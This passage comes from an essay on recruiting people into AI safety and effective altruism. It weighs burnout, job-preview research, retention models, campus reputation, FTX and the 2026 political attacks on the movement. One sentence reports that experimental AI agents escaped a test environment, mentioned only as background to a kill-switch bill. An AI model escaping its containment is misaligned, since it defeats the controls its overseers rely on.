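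Strohl's account doesn't mention a recruiter, and people can talk themselves into such a life without one. But an organiser makes this kind of mistake more likely by giving the mathematics student six weeks to choose a career and spending those weeks describing AI catastrophe. Trying the research for a summer before deciding would reduce the risk.

Stepping back is harder when a person's friends and income come from the same place. The Constellation essay describes people who work, live, eat lunch and spend weekends with AI safety researchers. One well-connected resident arrived fairly sure they would make a major life change to join the field, burned out quickly, and moved back towards a more conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, so the surroundings may only have made an old problem worse.

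A senior programme manager quoted in the same essay suspects that burnout is common even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify a break. Elsewhere, someone who left work with children for a supposedly higher-impact career wrote that it went badly for years. They kept going because many people they knew were also suffering and still working. By the time they tried to return, they had become worse at their old job. A recruiter could have reduced this risk by telling them at the start that leaving would be respectable and helping them keep their old skills and contacts.

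Researchers could separate the effects of recruiting from those of the work by comparing people whom organisers pressed to join with people in similar jobs who applied unprompted. If the pressed group burned out more, recruiting would be a likely cause, though people who give in to pressure may also find it harder to set limits at work. The surveys so far don't make this comparison.

### Burnout in AI safety and among activists

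Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare, EA community building and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, and most were aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in the field. The most common complaint, reported by 68 per cent, was difficulty switching off from work. Fifty-nine per cent reported some experience of burnout, 56 per cent guilt and 54 per cent anxiety or worry. Forty-five per cent had considered cutting back or leaving, and 52 per cent said that psychological difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

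These results fit the idea that guilt and poor boundaries wear people down. One respondent wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives", and another described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout. But the sample is small, people with problems were probably more likely to answer, and the figures cover much more than AI safety. The category "considered cutting back or leaving" also includes people who thought about it once and stayed.

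Reported burnout in AI safety is not obviously worse than in other demanding careers. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) found that burnout among technology workers had risen by 11 points in a year. If AI safety shares academia's insecure jobs and long hours, much of its burnout may have ordinary causes. The comparison is loose, though, because the surveys asked different questions and relied on volunteers.

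Studies of activists offer a closer parallel to the moral pressure. George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016) describes research by Paul Gorski and a colleague, based on interviews with 22 campaigners for social justice and human rights. Seventeen of them (77 per cent) attributed illnesses to burnout. One had caught pneumonia twice, and two others blamed stress for their cancer, though interviews can't establish that stress caused it. Gorski said that activists often neglect their own well-being because caring for themselves seems to betray their selflessness.

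According to Refinery29 (2022), about half the activists in one of Gorski's studies gave up organising. Gorski also found that feeling personally responsible for ending oppression was one cause of burnout. In interviews with 17 American animal rights activists, he found that the movement's culture and infighting also contributed. His studies were small and he deliberately sought out people who had burned out, so they can't show how common burnout is among activists. The half who quit were also half of those who burned out, which is a much smaller share of everyone who joined. The studies do show that people who feel responsible for a vast problem describe much the same guilt about resting, whether the problem is racism or AI.

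### Candid job descriptions

If recruiters caused burnout by overselling the work, describing it honestly should help people stay. Since the 1950s, industrial psychologists have tested a similar idea, the "realistic job preview", which tells applicants the bad parts of a job along with the good. In theory, people who wouldn't like the job will turn it down, and the rest will be less disappointed, better prepared for the stress and more trusting of an employer who was frank with them.

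*Too Legit to Quit?* (Solove, 2015) summarises four meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. The correlations they found between receiving a job preview and leaving the job ranged from −0.04 to −0.09. The latest, from 2011, found −0.07 for people who chose to leave and −0.04 for all departures. If half of all new employees quit, a correlation of −0.07 means that about 46 or 47 in every hundred quit after a preview, compared with 53 or 54 without one. The effect is small, but previews cost very little.

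Individual trials of realistic job previews often find no significant effect. *The Effects of Realistic Job Previews on Turnover* (Black, 1988) followed 96 new stock clerks at a defence plant for a year and found no significant reduction in the number who quit. In *Implementing realistic job previews and expectation-lowering procedures* (2002), a preview alone made no significant difference to how many days people worked, though combining it with a general exercise in lowering expectations may have had a larger effect. Small trials like Black's provide little evidence about an effect this weak, because an experiment would need about 1,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.07.

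Solove thought that poor design had hidden a larger effect. Many earlier job previews were vague, or described the company instead of the job. At a call centre, Solove tested a preview meant to be accurate, specific, broad, credible and focused on what mattered most. Employees who received it stayed slightly longer and quit at a slightly lower rate, but neither difference was statistically significant.

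Previews seem to do more for complex jobs, managers and people with a university education, which makes them more promising for AI safety than the averages suggest. The evidence conflicts on when to give them. *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (1998), a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that timing mattered, and according to Solove its results favoured previews given just before hiring. The 2011 analysis favoured previews given after hiring. These may help people cope, but they come too late to inform the decision to join, and informing that decision is the main moral reason to give a preview.

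Graef (2020), in *Umbrella summary*, reports that realistic job previews make an employer seem more honest but less attractive, and warns against using them carelessly where applicants are scarce. AI safety fellowships have many times more applicants than places, so they can fill their places even if previews put some people off. For an organiser trying to hire a head of operations, where suitable candidates are rare, deterring one is a greater loss, but so is having the person hired resign after a month.

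None of these experiments tested manipulative recruitment. Their control groups mostly received ordinary recruitment, and the stock clerks and call-centre workers who took part had not rebuilt their lives around a cause. Telling the mathematics student about short contracts and burnout might help more than a job preview helps a clerk, because the student has more to lose by choosing badly. It might also help less, because someone convinced that the world is ending may ignore the warning.

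### What an early departure costs

Recruiters usually count the people who join, but it is harder to see how many stay. The Constellation essay points out that someone who completes a fellowship and leaves six months later, unhappy and badly managed, still counts as a success in the conversion statistics. About 80 per cent of MATS fellows were found to remain in AI safety, but Bene notes that even this figure may partly reflect people moving between temporary posts.

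Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained researcher does one unit of useful work a year. In the first year, a recruit produces little and takes up so much of a senior colleague's time that the field loses half a unit overall. A recruit who stays for five years then adds 3.5 units, while one who leaves after a year has cost the field half a unit. If $s$ is the chance of staying on from each year to the next, the average recruit adds, over five years,

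$$-0.5 + s + s^2 + s^3 + s^4.$$

If people who joined after an open invitation have a 90 per cent chance of staying each year, they add an average of 2.6 units. If people who joined under pressure have a 70 per cent chance, they add 1.3. An organiser who pressures 20 people into joining therefore does no more good than one who openly recruits 10, but reports twice as many recruits and uses twice as many training places. Over three years, one open recruit is still worth about 1.75 recruits who joined under pressure, so a shorter deadline changes the comparison only slightly.

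Early departures do more harm when someone else could have taken the recruit's place. Suppose the next person on the waiting list would do 95 per cent as much useful work as the mathematics student. If pressure makes the student 5 percentage points more likely than that person to leave before doing anything useful, the organiser has gained nothing by recruiting the student.

Nobody has measured whether people who join AI safety under pressure leave sooner. Barker's retention figures for the Unification Church are the closest evidence, but they include nobody who joined without such pressure.

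Some departures are good news. A student who finds after a month that they hate the research, and goes back to medical statistics, has wasted little training and may save more lives there. More is lost when people stay miserable for two years because they think leaving would be shameful.

### People who work flat out by choice

Many people work extremely hard for years and are glad they did. Salamon was enthusiastic about people who push their limits on work that excites them, but admitted that this can blur into burnout. Some respondents to Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the questionnaire had no option for saying that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg compared this with behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people start doing worthwhile things again before they feel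 like it. An organiser who offers a frightened student something useful to do may be helping that student.

A sense of purpose can protect people, but it can also stop them from resting. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, felt a high when she first took existential risks seriously, and later struggled with guilt and cycles of overwork. The survey also mainly reached people still working on these problems, so it may have missed many people whose sense of purpose didn't protect them.

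In *Live like you only have 10 years left*, Ruiz defends a life of urgency and intense focus. He grants that living fast has downsides but thinks it may be necessary for people who want to shape what happens. He was answering *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, an essay by someone who had thought about short timelines and planned to carry on much as normal. Ruiz is right that people may reasonably give up comfort for something they care about. But over ten years, a breakdown in the first year could lose more work than the overwork gained, so his argument suits people who can keep up the pace without breaking down.

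*Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* recommends settling in for a "long war" by working at a sustainable pace and living a good life meanwhile. A commenter asked whether this meant giving up on the possibility that powerful AI arrives very soon. Another questioned in reply whether the people who focus on that possibility are working on it or only panicking. The first commenter has a point, because if the crucial decisions come within months, making them well matters more than sparing a few people from exhaustion. People may choose to exhaust themselves in such an emergency, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to trick them into doing so.

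An organiser who believes in such a deadline could openly ask an experienced security engineer for six months of very hard work, with an agreed end date and paid leave afterwards. The organiser would have little reason to ask the same of the mathematics student, who would spend most of those six months learning the basics.

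## Reputation and trust

Unlike burnout, which harms the recruit first, a bad reputation harms people who never met the recruit or the recruiter. The gifted mathematics student will probably meet the AI safety field through one organiser and have little else to judge it by. If the student finds out that the organiser invented a deadline, the student has a reason to doubt the next researcher or policy adviser who talks about an AI catastrophe, and may pass that doubt on to friends.

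### A shared cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 student groups each recruit 10 people a year without using pressure. One group then starts pressuring people and gains 2 more recruits, but this slightly damages the field's reputation, and 5 people who would have joined stay away. That loss is spread evenly across all 100 groups, so the group using pressure loses only 0.05 recruits. Its organiser reports 11.95 recruits instead of 10, while the field as a whole has 3 fewer.

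If every group presses, each gains 2 recruits, loses 5 and ends up with 7. If one organiser then stops pressing, their group drops from 7 recruits to 5.05. Overfishing works the same way, because each boat keeps its whole catch while all the boats share the shrinking stock.

A funder who compares groups will wrongly conclude that pressure improves recruiting. If half the groups use pressure, they report 9.5 recruits each and the others report 7.5. Pressure seems to add 2 recruits per group, although every group had 10 when none used it.

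Unlike most fishing crews, organisers generally want the whole field to do well, so an organiser who knew about the 5 missing people would probably stop. But groups seldom hear from the people they put off. Hawking warns in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* that even asking them helps little, since they may give a vague answer to end the conversation. If someone leaves a talk and tells their most promising friends that the group is a thinly veiled cult, the organisers will "almost never find out".

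A few reckless organisers are enough to cause the damage. If each of 100 organisers has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the cost and pressing too hard, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent.

Some of the loss does fall on the group that caused it, because rumours spread mostly within one campus. In the example, an organiser would have a selfish reason to stop if their own group bore more than 40 per cent of the loss. But student organisers graduate, so a rumour that starts in an organiser's last year mainly hurts whoever takes over.

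### Campus rumours and a newspaper investigation

When Hawking asked around at university about the local EA group, some people confidently said that EA wanted to trick students into signing away their future income in return for joining, which was enough to keep Hawking away. A friend who worked on Bayesian statistics called EA a cult, apparently without having been to any of its events, and other mathematicians there said much the same. Such students are among those AI safety recruiters would most like to meet.

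This is one person's impression of one university. Banerjee had also heard that the group at Columbia was a cult, but writes in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that this was intriguing, and joined. Hawking later warmed to EA too, through older members who never tried to convert anyone. So a bad first impression can fade, and fewer people are lost permanently than are initially put off.

Organisers were not very worried. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that when CEA asked some organisers in May 2023 how concerned they were about their group's image on campus, the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Their answers may understate the problem, though, if Hawking is right that organisers are the last to hear the rumours.

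AI safety groups drew press attention as they grew. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post investigation that ran in the Anchorage Daily News, reported AI safety groups on about 20 campuses, most of them new. The foundation Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to deal with rogue AI. Its fellowship paid undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses.

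The article focused on Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's group. His plan, *The Tree of Life* (2022), drew on similar plans at Georgia Tech and Harvard. It compared the group to a tree, with a large number of students as the soil and a "funnel" carrying the most promising ones up the trunk. Mukobi's email advertising a seminar on AI safety warned of human extinction and offered free bubble tea, but didn't mention EA. When the reporter told him that some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.

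This was open recruiting by the definitions used earlier. Students who came for a seminar on AI safety got one, and the article quotes nobody who felt tricked or pressured. A student might still have wanted to know about the movement and the money behind the group, and a reader who learns about them from a newspaper will suspect that someone was hiding them.

In the most awkward line of his plan, Mukobi wrote that the group would guard against "reputational hazards" by concentrating on students and not approaching "unaligned AI professors". He had published the plan, so nobody exposed a secret, but in a newspaper the line makes it look as if the group preferred an audience that couldn't argue back.

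In a statement reproduced in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, Open Philanthropy replied that it was excited by the groups' work and hoped their members would become researchers, governance experts and advocates. The statement answers the charge that the groups do nothing useful, but not the suspicion that so much money might buy students' agreement.

### The charge in AI policy disputes

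In September 2026 the charge moved from campuses to national politics. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several AI executives called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying that organisations linked to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

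Very little of this criticism concerns recruiting. Sacks objects mainly to the policies. *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) describes Sacks's theory that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety to get rules that will hurt their competitors. Other officials object to EA's beliefs. One under secretary called them "pretty dystopian", and a White House memo accused EA of preferring shrimp to families.

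EA has critics on the other side too. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls EA "a dangerous cult" and begins the case against it with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA is too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

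Other critics trace money and personal connections. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* objects that Open Philanthropy pays for a journalism programme. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for a Stanford student newspaper, Wang (2026) examined an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Wang linked a leader of one of the two non-profits that helped organise the letter to EA through an account on EA's online forum, a 2016 conference talk and a former employer that had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund.

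Even if these facts are all true, they don't show that anyone deceived the 1,300 people who signed. People who agree about a danger often know one another and apply to the same funders. But these facts make it easy to present a letter from many people as the work of a few.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, similarly discounts Coxon's warning. Goertzel accepts that the fears seem heartfelt, but gives the warning less weight because Coxon already belonged to a network of people who shared them before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Those ties are relevant if someone presents Coxon as an ordinary programmer who became frightened by what he saw, but they have no bearing on whether the fears are correct.

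The closest thing to a complaint about recruiting comes from The Dossier, a partisan newsletter. *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that EA money built a fake grassroots movement to recruit conservatives to the cause of AI regulation. The allegation is about political campaigners and doesn't address how organisers treat students.

Recruiting contributed to the attacks of 2026 because it brought so many people into AI safety through a single movement, not because organisers were pushy. Even someone who joined a student group in 2016 under no pressure now has a connection to that movement that a reporter can find in an afternoon. Recruiting through engineering societies, government and ordinary university departments would have left the field with fewer such connections, however energetic the recruiters were.

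### FTX

The worst damage to EA's reputation came from Bankman-Fried's fraud. He had promised much of his fortune to EA causes before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and he was later convicted. Many people took the affair as proof of what happens when someone thinks good ends excuse bad means. It is unclear whether he reasoned that way. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* quotes an interview in which he described his ethical talk as "this dumb game we woke westerners play". If he meant it, the good ends were a cover story, but the association still hurt EA.

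A month after the collapse, the research group Rethink Priorities and CEA jointly surveyed EA's members. According to *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, about half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations, its leaders, or the community and its norms. Over 30 per cent had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures. Average satisfaction fell by half a point to one point, to about 7.5 out of 10.

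The summary of these results called the fall small, but several readers disagreed. One pointed out that averages on such scales are usually between 7 and 9.5, so a full point is a large part of the range. Among the 951 people who gave ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43 per cent had become less satisfied and 4 per cent more satisfied.

Trust did not recover quickly. *Updates on community health survey results* reports that in a later survey, members trusted CEA and Open Philanthropy slightly less than they had just after FTX's collapse. Forty-six per cent wanted EA to change more because of FTX than it already had, and 26 per cent disagreed. Fewer people also pledged to give away a share of their income through Giving What We Can, an EA organisation. In 2023, new pledges were running about 70 per cent below the previous year's rate, though reduced outreach funding may partly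 explain the drop.

Few outsiders seemed to connect EA with FTX. Of 233 students who had heard of EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or its founder when interviewers asked what EA meant or how they had come across it. Among members of the general public who knew of EA, only about 1 per cent mentioned FTX. But these questions weren't about what people disliked about EA, so the answers probably understate the harm. The few members of the public who knew about both had a much lower opinion of EA than the rest, by roughly 1.5 standard deviations, although that estimate is very uncertain.

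A scandal about manipulative recruiting would be far smaller than the FTX scandal, but it would probably also hurt members and outsiders who know the field well the most. These groups supply the field's staff, money and advice.

### Brand problems and trust problems

hbesceli, who also argues that growth has narrowed EA's thinking, believes CEA misunderstood what FTX had done. CEA's strategy treated the collapse mainly as damage to EA's brand, to be repaired with better communications. But EA's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so hbesceli says the fraud happened within EA as well as to it, and people were at least partly right to lose trust. The remedy for that is to become more trustworthy, through better governance, openness and accountability.

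One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether learning the truth would improve people's opinion of the field. If it would, the field has a brand problem. The rumour that EA makes students sign away their future income is mostly a brand problem, because EA encourages a voluntary pledge to give 10 per cent, and an organiser can correct the rumour by explaining that. If the truth would worsen people's opinion, the field has a trust problem. A friendly explanation will not reassure students who learn that a group records their conversations in a contact database without asking, so the group has to ask permission or stop.

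CEA still leans towards the first diagnosis. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told the AFP news agency in November 2026 that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that EA could explain itself better. CEA's strategy also calls for messaging that is both honest and positive, and hbesceli asks what happens when something true and relevant isn't positive.

Some of hbesceli's readers thought this too harsh. A former CEA employee said that the real crisis of confidence colleagues had over FTX suggested they cared about doing right, and that at some point people had to accept there had been one bad actor and move on. A communications professional saw no point in giving newcomers a full account of EA's faults, because at that stage they only want to know whether EA can help them do good. That advice is reasonable for a poster but poor for an organiser who wants the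 mathematics student to give up medical statistics, since EA's faults may affect the student's decision.

### A worried public

Recruiters in 2021 were trying to interest people in a danger that few took seriously. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

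Concern about AI is already high, so the field may gain more from having its advice trusted than from winning another convert. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped from a test environment. Two days later, as Wang recounts, a congressman introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems. Nobody can recruit and train a policy adviser in two days, so legislators in that position rely on people they already trust.

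AI safety already has a weak reputation. Transformer argues that the public can hardly tell it from EA, and quotes a former Biden official who said that the left in Washington thinks EAs are "the devil". As Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, explained, part of the difficulty is that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust people's stated motives when acting on those motives leads to the same results as deliberately seeking power. A recruiter who hides an aim from a student gives outsiders another reason to distrust those motives.

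Credibility also affects whether the field can attract the experienced people it lacks. An official with fifteen years' service risks a professional reputation by joining something that colleagues call a cult, while a first-year student can leave a club with a bad name after a term. Experienced people who do join may still feel unwelcome. Two of Transformer's readers complained that AI safety organisations treat outsiders badly, and one said that newcomers who don't share the fear of doom are "made to feel crazy or ostracized".

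However, the polls don't show that the field has enough support. People may want AI to slow down because they worry about jobs or data centres, and public concern doesn't provide staff to run a security team. The polls weaken the case for pressing students, but the field still needs to recruit.

### Attacks, image and candour

Opponents would probably attack the field however well its organisers behaved. Forlini describes the campaign against EA as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to laws, and that motive doesn't depend on organisers' conduct. The accusations also conflict. Sacks thinks EA wants to restrict the AI industry, and Connor Williams thinks it is too close to the industry to stop it, so no change in conduct could satisfy both.

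The campaign doesn't seem to have worked on the public, either. Hostility to AI apparently grew after the campaign began, and Futrelle notes that most Americans have never heard of EA. This is evidence against the claim that one organiser's pushy messages could turn the country against AI safety. The damage would probably be limited to students, academics and officials who meet the field directly. They can compare the accusations with what they have seen, so an organiser's conduct matters more to them than a Defense Department slogan.

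Worrying about image can also make people less honest. Mukobi's plan to avoid sceptical professors is a mild example. hbesceli reports that many people with long experience of EA call themselves "EA-adjacent" or drop the label, partly because of its disadvantages, though some no longer feel they belong. If a recruiter plays down a connection to protect their image, a critic could discover it later. Disclosing it in the first conversation may put off a few students, but the rest won't first learn about it from a newspaper.

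Keeping quiet about the danger has drawbacks too. According to Transformer, researchers for years discussed AI safety mainly with executives and policymakers, partly because they feared setting off a race to build the technology. The fear had some basis, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 book warning about superintelligence helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But the secrecy caused distrust and left others to explain AI to the public.

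Groups that now address the public face a similar choice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content, and that videos backed by such groups don't always mention the most dire forecasts. A video on how fast AI is improving isn't dishonest. But if its makers mainly fear extinction and never say so, viewers who find out later may feel they were recruited under false pretences, much as The Dossier claims conservatives were.

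Organisers therefore don't need to sound moderate to protect the field's reputation. An organiser who lowered the 10 per cent estimate to seem more respectable would sound less like a member of a cult, but the mathematics student would be right not to trust them.
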